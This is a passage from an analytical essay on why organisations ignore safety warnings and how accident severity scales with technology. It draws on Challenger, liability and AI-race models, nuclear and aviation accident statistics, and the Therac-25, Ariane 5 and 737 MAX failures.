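The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer", which fits the amoral calculator theory. But the wish to please NASA can't explain the decision by itself, because losing a shuttle and its crew would harm both NASA and Thiokol far more than a delay. If the harm were a thousand times as great, launching would make sense only to someone who thought that waiting would cut the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 1,000. The managers must therefore also have believed that the risk was small, and normalization explains that belief.

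Vaughan began studying the accident when the official account seemed to show calculating managers who broke rules to launch on time. She concluded that it resulted from a mistake, not misconduct. In her reading, the waivers were part of NASA's procedures, and both engineers and managers had accepted erosion year after year. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, because each success became a reason to accept the risk again. Vaughan replies that engineers based each acceptance on tests and calculations. The tests were real, but a margin of 5 per cent was a poor reason for confidence when nobody fully understood how the joint sealed.

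*System Effects* explains that O-ring damage did not stand out as a danger signal because many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission. Information was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature was cut to a single page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way division of labour and hierarchy hide information without anyone intending it. She argues that on the evening before the launch everyone followed the usual rules of engineering debate, which required numbers. Boisjoly had photographs of the soot but admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern.

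Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's account neglects power. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he argued that managers under pressure to launch had overridden engineers who opposed them, and that describing this as culture obscures who made the decision. He didn't count Challenger among his normal accidents. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) illustrates his concern, because its summary of Vaughan's book highlights isolated knowledge and the dismissal of bad test results as causes in addition to schedule pressure. Vaughan does address that pressure, in a chapter on what she calls the culture of production, in which everyone sees schedules and cost limits as an ordinary part of the job.

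Vaughan seems right about 1981 to 1985 and Perrow about the night before the launch. Normalization explains why engineers who knew about the erosion kept approving flights. But by 27 January, Thiokol's engineers no longer thought the risk was normal for a launch in such cold, and they lost the argument because four managers could decide without them. Marshall's director, William Lucas, later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. He had a clear motive to say so after the disaster, but if his testimony is true, it mattered a great deal that a few people controlled what others heard.

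The Challenger case only partly supports the claim that organisations ignore warnings because of money. Thiokol had a contract to protect, but NASA was a state agency, and its managers pressed for the launch with no profit at stake. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the shuttle Columbia's fatal flight in 2003 made Vaughan's study look prescient. Foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA's managers had come to accept this as well.

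### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

Even if managers estimate a danger perfectly, they may not have enough reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed one cause of this in 1986, which is that a firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a firm with assets A spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident that does damage D is 1/(1 + x). The firm picks x to minimise its own expected cost:

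x + min(D, A)/(1 + x)

The cost is lowest when one more unit of precaution reduces expected liability by one unit. This happens when (1 + x)² = min(D, A), so the firm picks x = √min(D, A) − 1. Society bears all the damage, so the best level of precaution for society is x = √D − 1. The table shows the results for A = 100.

| Damage D | Firm's precaution | Expected harm | Precaution society would want | Expected harm with it |
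|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 99 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 100,000 | 999 | 1,000 |

In the model, a firm stops adding precautions once the damage exceeds its assets, so expected harm then grows in proportion to the damage. If firms had to pay for all the damage, they would take more care, and a hundredfold increase in damage would raise expected harm only tenfold. The model therefore gives a reason why errors would become more harmful as machines become more powerful, even if the machines are no harder to control.

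The model also predicts which warnings a calculating firm will act on. If an engineer shows that an accident would do damage of 10,000 instead of 100, the firm changes nothing. If the engineer shows that accidents are four times as likely at the relevant levels of precaution, the firm raises its precaution, x, from 9 to 19. Warnings about the worst possible accidents should therefore have the least effect on the firms least able to pay for the damage.

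Compulsory insurance could fix this if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set premiums to match. With damage of 10,000 and full cover, the firm would spend 99 on precautions and 100 on premiums. That is more than it owns, so its business would have to earn enough to cover the cost. If the insurer can't observe precautions, it has to charge the same premium whatever the firm does, so the firm has no financial reason to take precautions.

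The model assumes that courts always identify the responsible firm and that managers care only about the firm's money. In practice, managers may fear for their reputations, face prison or not want to kill anyone. The model also assumes that managers know the true probability, which Challenger's managers did not.

### Racing

Competition can produce the same neglect even when the people taking the risk would suffer from the disaster themselves. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a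 disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, meaning a probability s of avoiding disaster, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes if s is greater than d/e, so the leader cuts its safety level to d/e to prevent this. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.1, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

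The main result is that extra teams and greater enmity can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill in winning the race. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also make it more likely. Suppose enmity is 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 0.6. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.3. With four such teams, the level is 0.15. If there are two teams and both know each other's capability and their own, the winner's safety level averages 0.2, because rivals who know they are close take more risks.

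Warnings do little in this model because every team already knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. If only one team acts on a warning, the risk can even rise. In the example with an 80 per cent risk, the follower's safety level is 0.1. If the leader took more care and the follower changed nothing, the follower would win and the risk would rise to 90 per cent. Warnings would help only if they led the teams to slow down together or to care less about losing.

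These results depend heavily on the assumptions that care always slows a team down, that the first to finish takes everything and that no regulator intervenes. If customers refused to buy unreliable AI, for instance, a team that cut corners might fall behind. The model shows that a race could lead well-informed people to an outcome they dread, but it can't show that real companies are in such a race.

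### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most advanced AI are drifting as NASA did. It takes four mechanisms from Vaughan and Dekker: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. It illustrates them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Most importantly, it argues that a company can complete all its safety procedures and still drift, because the drift happens through those procedures, as it did in NASA's flight reviews.

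They argue that production pressure at AI companies comes from commercial rivals and from the contest between the United States and China, and that it has reversed the burden of proof, so that those who want caution must make the case for it. False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and does no visible harm after release, and the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. A later section covers experiments on near misses that test whether people reason this way. The main evidence for structural secrecy is the public resignations of safety researchers, who said that their employers put products first. This evidence is weaker than the Challenger memos because people who leave in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

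The evidence that oversight of AI is eroding is mixed. AI companies write, apply and enforce many of their own safety policies, similar to how Boeing's employees certified much of the 737 MAX. But Barkett and colleagues also describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight that has barely begun can't have eroded much. Missing oversight may be just as dangerous, but it would have to be built, whereas NASA already had reviews and needed to make them work.

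Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. If 90 per cent of all organisations that handle dangerous technology showed all four mechanisms, and the mechanisms had no effect on safety, three disasters picked at random would still all show them 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered. This suggests the pattern is real, but if it is nearly universal, researchers can't use it to identify which organisations are about to fail. To do that, they would need to compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that did not, and look for the mechanisms without knowing which were which.

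Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that AI companies are normalizing risk. A company that revises its safety policy may be doing so, or it may be learning from experience. They suggest examining many revisions together to tell the two apart. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. Changes that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive would suggest normalization. The test uses public documents and can be run before a disaster happens, though it will be hard to apply when a rival's release and a new safety finding arrive in the same month.

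## What long-run accident statistics show

If engineers learn from failures and add backups, accidents should become rarer. But the worst accidents should get worse as machines become more powerful if firms neglect damage they could never pay for, as in Shavell's model. In nuclear power, accidents apparently did become rarer while the worst ones became more severe.

### Nuclear accidents in dollars

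Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, listed 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each. They included any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage, and they searched mines, fuel factories and transport as well as power plants. The cost covers destroyed property, emergency response, evacuation, clean-up, lost output, fines and legal claims, in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for each death. This puts a meltdown and a leaking pipe on the same scale, but it also makes the results depend on disputed death tolls, since every 1,000 deaths attributed to an accident add $6 billion.

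Cheap accidents often go unrecorded, so the main analysis uses only the 103 that cost more than $20 million. Wheatley and colleagues calculated an error rate by dividing the number of accidents each year by the number of reactors in operation. Their trend line starts at about 16 accidents a year per 1,000 reactors in 1970, and they estimate a rate of 2 or 3 for 2014. The rate dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and has been roughly level since.

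The severity of accidents changed around 1980, soon after the one at Three Mile Island. The median cost of an accident above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, and accidents also became rarer. But total damage rose because the most expensive accidents became far more expensive. Of the 15 costliest, the 11 before 1980 cost $33 billion altogether and the 4 since then cost $216 billion. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami led to three meltdowns, caused $166 billion of damage, nearly 60 per cent of the total for all accidents on the list.

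### How a heavy tail behaves

Wheatley and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, describes the accidents since 1980 well. With x as the damage in millions of dollars, the share of accidents above $20 million that cost more than x is

(20/x)^0.55

With an exponent of 0.55, the number of accidents above a given level of damage falls to about 28 per cent of its previous value each time that level rises tenfold. Out of 100 accidents above $20 million, about 28 will exceed $200 million, 8 will exceed $2 billion and 2 will exceed $20 billion.

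In an exponential distribution, by contrast, the share of accidents above a given level of damage shrinks by a constant factor each time that level rises by a fixed amount, so enormous accidents practically never happen. If half of all accidents above $20 million cost more than $283 million, as they did before 1980, an exponential curve puts only about 0.5 per cent of them above $2 billion. The Pareto curve puts 8 per cent there, although its typical accident is much cheaper. This comparison only illustrates how the curves differ, and the actual accidents before 1980 fit the exponential curve badly.

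An exponent below 1 means that the distribution has no finite average. Real damage must have some upper limit, but the average then depends mostly on where that limit is. Wheatley and colleagues calculated an average of $1.5 billion per accident if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times as high and $20 billion if it is a hundred times as high. The record of past accidents can't show which limit is right, so nobody can reliably estimate the average or the total harm from such a technology.

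Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, suggest how such a tail could arise. In their model an accident meets a series of safety barriers, and each barrier that fails multiplies the damage. If 28 per cent of accidents get past each barrier and the damage grows tenfold each time, then 28 per cent do at least 10 times the initial damage, 8 per cent at least 100 times and 2 per cent at least 1,000 times, which is roughly the Pareto curve above. In this model, preventing faults would make accidents rarer, but those that still happened would be just as likely to escalate. To thin the tail, engineers would have to stop more accidents at each barrier. If only 10 per cent got past each one, the share doing at least 100 times the initial damage would fall from 8 per cent to 1 per cent.

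### Did the tail really get heavier?

The list of the costliest accidents makes it possible to check both curves.

| Damage above | Exponential curve matched to the earlier median | Actual share before 1980 | Pareto curve for later accidents | Actual share since 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 16% (7 of 44) | 8% | 7% (4 of 59) |
| $5 billion | almost 0 | 2% (1 of 44) | 5% | 5% (3 of 59) |
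| $10 billion | almost 0 | 0 | 3% | 5% (3 of 59) |
| $100 billion | almost 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 2% (1 of 59) |

The Pareto curve fits the later accidents reasonably well. The exponential curve fits the earlier ones badly, because it puts almost no accidents above $2 billion, although there were seven. An exponential curve matched to the earlier mean, which was at least $750 million, would put about 7 per cent above $2 billion. Accidents above $2 billion made up a larger share of the total before 1980 than after. The later tail is heavier only above about $4 billion, where it consists of Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan.

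Three accidents are not much evidence of a trend. If the date made no difference, the three costliest of the 103 would all fall after 1980 about 18 per cent of the time. Wheatley and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two periods (p = 0.015), but their test compares whole distributions and is more sensitive to the middle than to the extremes, so the result is good evidence that the typical accident became less costly but weak evidence that the worst ones became worse.

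Tsuruga is also a doubtful example of a severe accident. Liquid sodium leaked at the experimental Monju reactor there, but no radiation was released. The reactor then stood idle for years, and the list puts the cost at $15.5 billion. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues later pointed out in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (2018) that events with little effect on safety can be very expensive, especially when operators conceal them or regulators respond with stricter rules.

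The cost estimates have changed a great deal. The 2015 list puts Chernobyl at $32 billion and Three Mile Island at $2.8 billion. The same team's revised figures, reported by Hakner (2016) in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, are $259 billion and $11 billion. Several costly accidents from the 1950s are also no longer in the top 15, including those at the weapons sites of Rocky Flats in Colorado and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. After the revision, Fukushima accounts for only about a third of all damage.

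Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) still found a median about 3.5 times smaller after Three Mile Island and an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6 in the published version of their paper. With the new costs, Chernobyl and Fukushima did nearly five times as much damage as the other 173 events together. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) concludes that accidents are "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity". Average severity, which those two accidents dominate, has increased, but median severity has fallen.

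Sornette and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with an earlier version of the data, which covered 99 events. They found that incidents became about 70 per cent rarer after Chernobyl, but that the distribution of damage did not differ significantly across three periods: before Three Mile Island, between the two accidents, and after Chernobyl. On that reading, the tail was always heavy, with an estimated exponent of about 0.7, and safety measures failed to thin it. This is less alarming than a tail that safety measures made heavier, and it needs fewer assumptions.

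Researchers also disagree about whether the very largest accidents form a separate class. Wheatley and colleagues call them "dragon kings", meaning events too large for even a heavy tail to account for. The evidence is stronger for radiation (p = 0.04), where 4 of the 15 largest releases stand well above the rest, than for cost, where the p-value is closer to 0.1. Two of the team, Wheatley and Sornette, show in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) that the results of such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution assumed for the ordinary events, although they too find significant outliers among nuclear accidents.

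The 2018 database is probably the best of these sources. It contains about 900 events, more than 90 per cent with official documentation, and Wheatley and colleagues rate it much higher in quality than the earlier list. They now call it "improper and misleading" to count accidents at experimental and weapons sites as core damage at commercial plants. Excluding those accidents leaves Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The researchers still describe the risk as heavy-tailed, with the three disasters dominating the cost.

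### Airliners

Flying has become much safer. ScienceBlog's *Airline Safety Continues to Improve, New MIT Study Shows* reports that Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) summarises an earlier study of his, which found improvement in every decade between, with one death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017.

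Deaths per boarding combine the error rate with severity. *Flying safer than ever*, by the aviation data company Cirium, provides figures that separate the two. Fatal accidents and passenger deaths have both fallen to about a fifth of their 1990s levels, so severity, measured as deaths per fatal accident, has hardly changed. Passenger numbers more than tripled over roughly the same period, so the fall in total harm came from a much lower error rate.

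Larger aircraft made the worst accident more damaging. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, carried more than twice as many passengers as earlier jets, and in 1977 two of them collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. No aviation accident since has killed more, although an even larger airliner entered service in 2007. A plane crash seldom kills many people besides those on board, so its death toll has a fairly firm upper limit, unlike that of a reactor accident. Because of this limit, a much lower accident rate can reliably reduce total harm.

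Even so, the number of deaths in a single year depends on a few crashes. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 the year before. But deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, because two crashes, in India and in Washington, DC, killed 305 people. The longer trend is more informative. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

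IATA also publishes a "fatality risk" per million flights, which adds up the share of people on board who died in each crash. A crash that kills everyone adds the same amount whether the aircraft held 10 people or 300, so the figure is mostly not a measure of severity. If airlines moved to larger aircraft and crashed equally often, deaths would rise but the fatality risk would not. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts the risk at 0.18 in 2016, 0.03 in 2023 and 0.17 in 2025, which suggests that a comparison of any two years means little.

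### Roads, chemical plants and disasters worldwide

Road traffic is closer to the "wide use" machine in the first section, whose errors were no worse than before but far more numerous. Cars in the United States became much faster and more powerful between 1921 and 2023, while deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 to about 1.3. Annual deaths still tripled, from about 13,000 to about 41,000, because distance driven grew almost 60-fold. Crash severity contributed little to the increase, since a fatal crash kills 1.1 people on average.

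In the chemical industry, the severity of an accident can depend on a plant's design as much as on its capability. In *Learning from Accidents* (1994), Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at the British company ICI, discusses the 1974 explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough, England. Only a small fraction of the plant's raw material reacted on each pass, so large amounts of hot, flammable liquid had to circulate under pressure. A more efficient reaction could have produced the same output with much less liquid to leak. The toxic gas that killed thousands at Bhopal, India, in 1984 was an intermediate product that the factory didn't need to store in bulk. Kletz argues that the safest way to limit an accident is to keep smaller amounts of dangerous material on site. His cases are weak evidence about error rates because the book doesn't count the plants that had no accidents.

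EM-DAT, an international disaster database, includes industrial, transport and other man-made accidents. *Technological Disasters* (2022), by CRED, the research centre that runs the database, counts 5,390 such disasters and 166,068 deaths between 2000 and 2021. The straight lines CRED fitted to the data fall by about 12 disasters and 357 deaths a year, from roughly 370 disasters and 11,300 deaths in 2000 to 120 disasters and 3,800 deaths in 2021. Deaths per disaster barely changed, from about 31 to 32, so total deaths declined because there were fewer disasters, not because there were fewer deaths per disaster.

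EM-DAT is a poor test of the damage claim, though. It records no exposure, so it can't give an error rate. Nearly 70 per cent of its entries are transport accidents, and CRED attributes much of the 2016–2018 rise in shipwrecks to the Mediterranean migrant crisis, not to any change in ships. EM-DAT also counts the 2015 crowd crush at Mina in Saudi Arabia as a technological disaster.

The record of financial losses is even less complete. Only 1 per cent of entries include a figure, and these add up to $63 billion, most of it from the Beirut port explosion and the *Prestige* and Deepwater Horizon oil spills. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that Fukushima alone cost well over twice as much, so EM-DAT's total can't include it at anything close to that figure.

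### Unrecorded accidents and rare ones

When smaller accidents go unreported, accidents can look rarer and more severe than they are. Suppose five accidents a year cost $30 million, $60 million, $300 million, $500 million and $900 million. If nobody records the two cheapest, the record contains three accidents with a median cost of $500 million. Once all five are recorded, the number of accidents rises and the median falls to $300 million, although nothing has changed at the plants. Wheatley and colleagues think that fuller reporting after Three Mile Island may explain part of the fall in median damage. If so, the accident rate has probably fallen further than they estimated.

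The 2015 list also relied on sources in English. It shows 7.4 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in North America from 1980 to 2014, and 2.5 in Western Europe. North American reactors may have had about three times the accident rate, but accidents there were also easier to find. Even in the 2018 database, which used broader sources, 55 per cent of the events relevant to reactor safety were in North America, which has 29 per cent of the world's operating experience. Its compilers note that the United States and Germany report fairly openly, while Russia, China, Japan and India vary in how much they disclose.

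The threshold for counting an accident also affects the trend. EM-DAT generally includes only accidents that kill at least 10 people or affect at least 100, so it misses nearly all car crashes. The road disasters it records became rarer over two decades, while the World Health Organization, which CRED cites, found that road deaths worldwide kept rising and reached 1.35 million in 2016. IATA counts an aircraft as having had an accident if repairs cost more than $1 million, and it has not adjusted that figure for inflation since 2005. Milder accidents now qualify, so the official rate understates the improvement in safety.

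Extreme accidents are so rare that, even with better reporting, it is hard to tell whether they are becoming less likely. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core meltdown per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning, depending on the database they used. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, cites only a few major accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years and calls the risk "low and declining". At Rose and Sweeting's rate, a fleet of 388 reactors would have a meltdown about once every ten years, but there would still be about a one-in-five chance of going 15 years without one. The absence of a meltdown in the 15 years after Fukushima is therefore only weak evidence that reactors have become safer.

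The same caution applies to evidence that reactors are more dangerous than engineers believed. Sornette and colleagues note that official risk studies implied at most one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. By then the industry had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, counting Fukushima once. If the official rate were right, the chance of three or more would be between 8 and 19 per cent. The rate was probably too low, but the accidents could have been bad luck.

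Luck also affects which events become disasters. The 2011 tsunami flooded a second plant, Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres from the first. Daini avoided a meltdown because it was managed skilfully and because one of its outside power lines survived, which kept information flowing to the control room. In a database of costs, this near miss counts as minor, even though a slightly different flood could have added another catastrophe to the very few on record.

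### Why later doesn't mean more capable

All these trends compare earlier years with later ones, not less capable machines with more capable ones. Fukushima counts among the later accidents, but the reactors that melted down there started up in the 1970s. Airliners fly no faster now than they did in 1970. Meanwhile, regulation, training, clean-up standards and the value of nearby property have all changed. If a modern accident costs more, it may be because people now clean up more thoroughly or because the property nearby is worth more.

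A better method is to compare machines of different capability in the same year, which researchers can also do when they look for rare, very severe errors in language models. IATA's 2025 figures allow a rough comparison of jets with turboprops, which are generally smaller and slower. The ranges account for 41 deaths that could have involved either type of aircraft.

| 2025 | Jets | Turboprops |
|---|---|---|
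| Flights | 35.0 million | 3.7 million |
| Fatal accidents | 4 | 4 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| Deaths on board per fatal accident | 76 to 87 | 12 to 22 |
| Total deaths on board | 305 to 346 | 48 to 89 |
| Deaths on board per million flights | 9 to 10 | 13 to 24 |

A fatal jet accident killed at least three times as many people as a fatal turboprop accident, so severity rose with capability. But fatal accidents were nearly ten times rarer per flight for jets, and a jet flight caused fewer deaths on average than a turboprop flight, even in a year with an unusually bad jet crash. Jets caused more deaths in total because airlines flew them so much more.

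Eight fatal accidents are too few to give precise ratios, and turboprops and jets also differ in who operates them. Over 2021–2025, turboprops had 3.8 times as many accidents of all kinds per flight as jets. Among IATA member airlines, which must pass a safety audit if eligible for one, the ratio was only 1.5. Most of the jets' advantage therefore seems to come from the airlines that fly them, or from the routes and airports they use, rather than from the aircraft themselves.

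## What accident inquiries show when a fault moves into a more capable machine

Looking at the same fault in two different machines gives a closer comparison than looking at jets and turboprops. Inquiries into accidents with a radiation therapy machine, a rocket and an airliner nearly allow this, because each machine contained a fault or design choice that had done little or no harm in a weaker system.

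### The Therac-25

In the 1970s the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR developed the Therac-20, which treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. They based it on an older machine that worked without a computer, and kept that machine's hardware interlocks, which stop the beam from turning on when something is wrong. AECL then built the Therac-25 without CGR, making it smaller, cheaper to produce and more powerful, with a beam of 25 million electronvolts instead of 20. AECL reused software from the earlier machines but left out many of the interlocks and relied on the software instead.

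Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, which gave six patients massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine makes X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, which takes about 100 times the current used in electron treatment. For X-ray treatment, a turntable moves the target and a filter into the beam; for electron treatment, it moves in magnets that spread the beam. If the machine fires the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, nothing weakens the beam before it reaches the patient.

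This happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already taken its settings from the first entry and missed the change, but another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed, so she pressed a key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same operator made and corrected the same mistake, and a second patient received an overdose and died of it within three weeks.

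Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then found the same bug in his Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, its fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, because the students edited their entries in unusual ways. The protective circuits never let the beam turn on. The bug may even have struck more often on the Therac-20 than on the Therac-25, where it killed people.

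The Therac-25's extra power had little to do with its overdoses. A Therac-20 without its hardware interlocks would presumably have given overdoses too. So unless losing safeguards is part of becoming more capable, the case doesn't support the claim that errors grow more damaging as technologies become more capable. Here the two were connected, because AECL could drop the interlocks only once a computer could do their work. Leveson and Turner saw other companies making the same choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that even where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

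The comparison with the Therac-20 also applies only to the two overdoses in Tyler. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, to a second software fault, and nobody established the causes of the first three with certainty.

### How AECL answered the hospitals

| Overdose | What hospitals and regulators reported or asked for | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
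| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The hospital's physicist says he asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam | Engineers told him it could not |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A consultant and the Canadian regulator asked for an independent check on the turntable's position | It blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure, and did not add the check |
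| Yakima, December 1985 | Staff reported a possible overdose | It sent two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible |
| Tyler, March 1986 | The physicist asked about other overdoses | It said it knew of none and suggested an electric shock |
| Tyler, April 1986 | The physicist and the operator learned to produce Malfunction 54 at will | It reproduced the fault and measured 25,000 rads |

After modifying the switch, AECL claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. This claim made later warnings less effective. Yakima's physicist wrote that because the manufacturer had just improved safety so much, the staff had not believed an overdose caused their patient's burns.

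The Canadian regulator's letter of 8 November 1985, sent before four of the six overdoses, also asked AECL to make the machine end a treatment after certain malfunctions, so that operators could not press a key to continue. AECL partly heeded this warning by reducing the number of times they could press the key from five to three. Full compliance might not have saved the patients in Tyler, since the first press of the "beam on" key was enough to deliver a huge dose.

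False alarms also played a part. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator in Tyler had learned to see stoppages as only an inconvenience. AECL changed its answer only after its own engineers produced the fault, which they did once Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, could explain that the operator had to type quickly.

The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 but let hospitals keep using it while AECL revised its repair plans. The last patient received his overdose in Yakima during these negotiations. He died of his injuries, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015). In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatments. The final repairs included an independent check on the turntable and a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Unlike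 fixing individual bugs, the circuit limits the damage from software errors that nobody has found yet.

Commercial pressure can only be inferred in this case. AECL and CGR cited competitive pressures when they ended their partnership, and the new design saved money. But AECL was state-owned, and no document that Leveson and Turner cite shows anyone there rejecting a hospital's report to protect sales. AECL's staff may have believed what they told hospitals. Their 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. No official investigation of the accidents took place, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so little is known about how AECL's managers made decisions.

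### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 rocket was faster than Ariane 4 but used practically the same software. It broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, with nobody on board. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a calculation inherited from Ariane 4.

The calculation ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not get that high in the roughly 40 seconds the calculation ran after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. A hypothetical peak of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have been less than a third of the limit, but five times that, 50,000, would have exceeded it.

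When the number exceeded the limit, the reference system's computer shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup, running identical software in parallel, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Ariane 5 did not need the calculation after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, and controllers had used that feature once, in 1989. The developers kept it in Ariane 5 to keep the software the same on both rockets, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

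The same shutdown would probably have destroyed an Ariane 4 too, so the severity of the error may hardly have changed. But Ariane 5's greater speed raised the error rate on a normal flight from practically zero to near certainty. A record of safe flights is poor evidence about the error rate when the new machine operates outside the old one's range.

The board reports no warning that Ariane 5 would fail in this way, but engineers had come close to finding the fault. They had identified seven numbers that could become too large, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they reasoned that these either had physical limits or left a large margin of safety. Nobody seems to have checked this against flight data, and the project's partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the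 system's specification.

Testing could also have exposed the fault. The original plan was to include the real reference systems in simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 the project team decided to use software models instead, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the simulator could not match their precision. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought that testing the complete system mattered more than precision.

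None of the recorded reasons is commercial. Limiting workload and sharing software may save money, but the board does not say that cost or the launch schedule influenced either decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On earlier 737s, a false reading from such a sensor mainly produced false warnings for the pilots, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to push the aircraft into a dive.

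Barkett and colleagues recount that MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations and gained more control over the aircraft during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if a separate instrument also measured a high g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far, and dropped the g-force condition, so that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) states that using only one contradicted both long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

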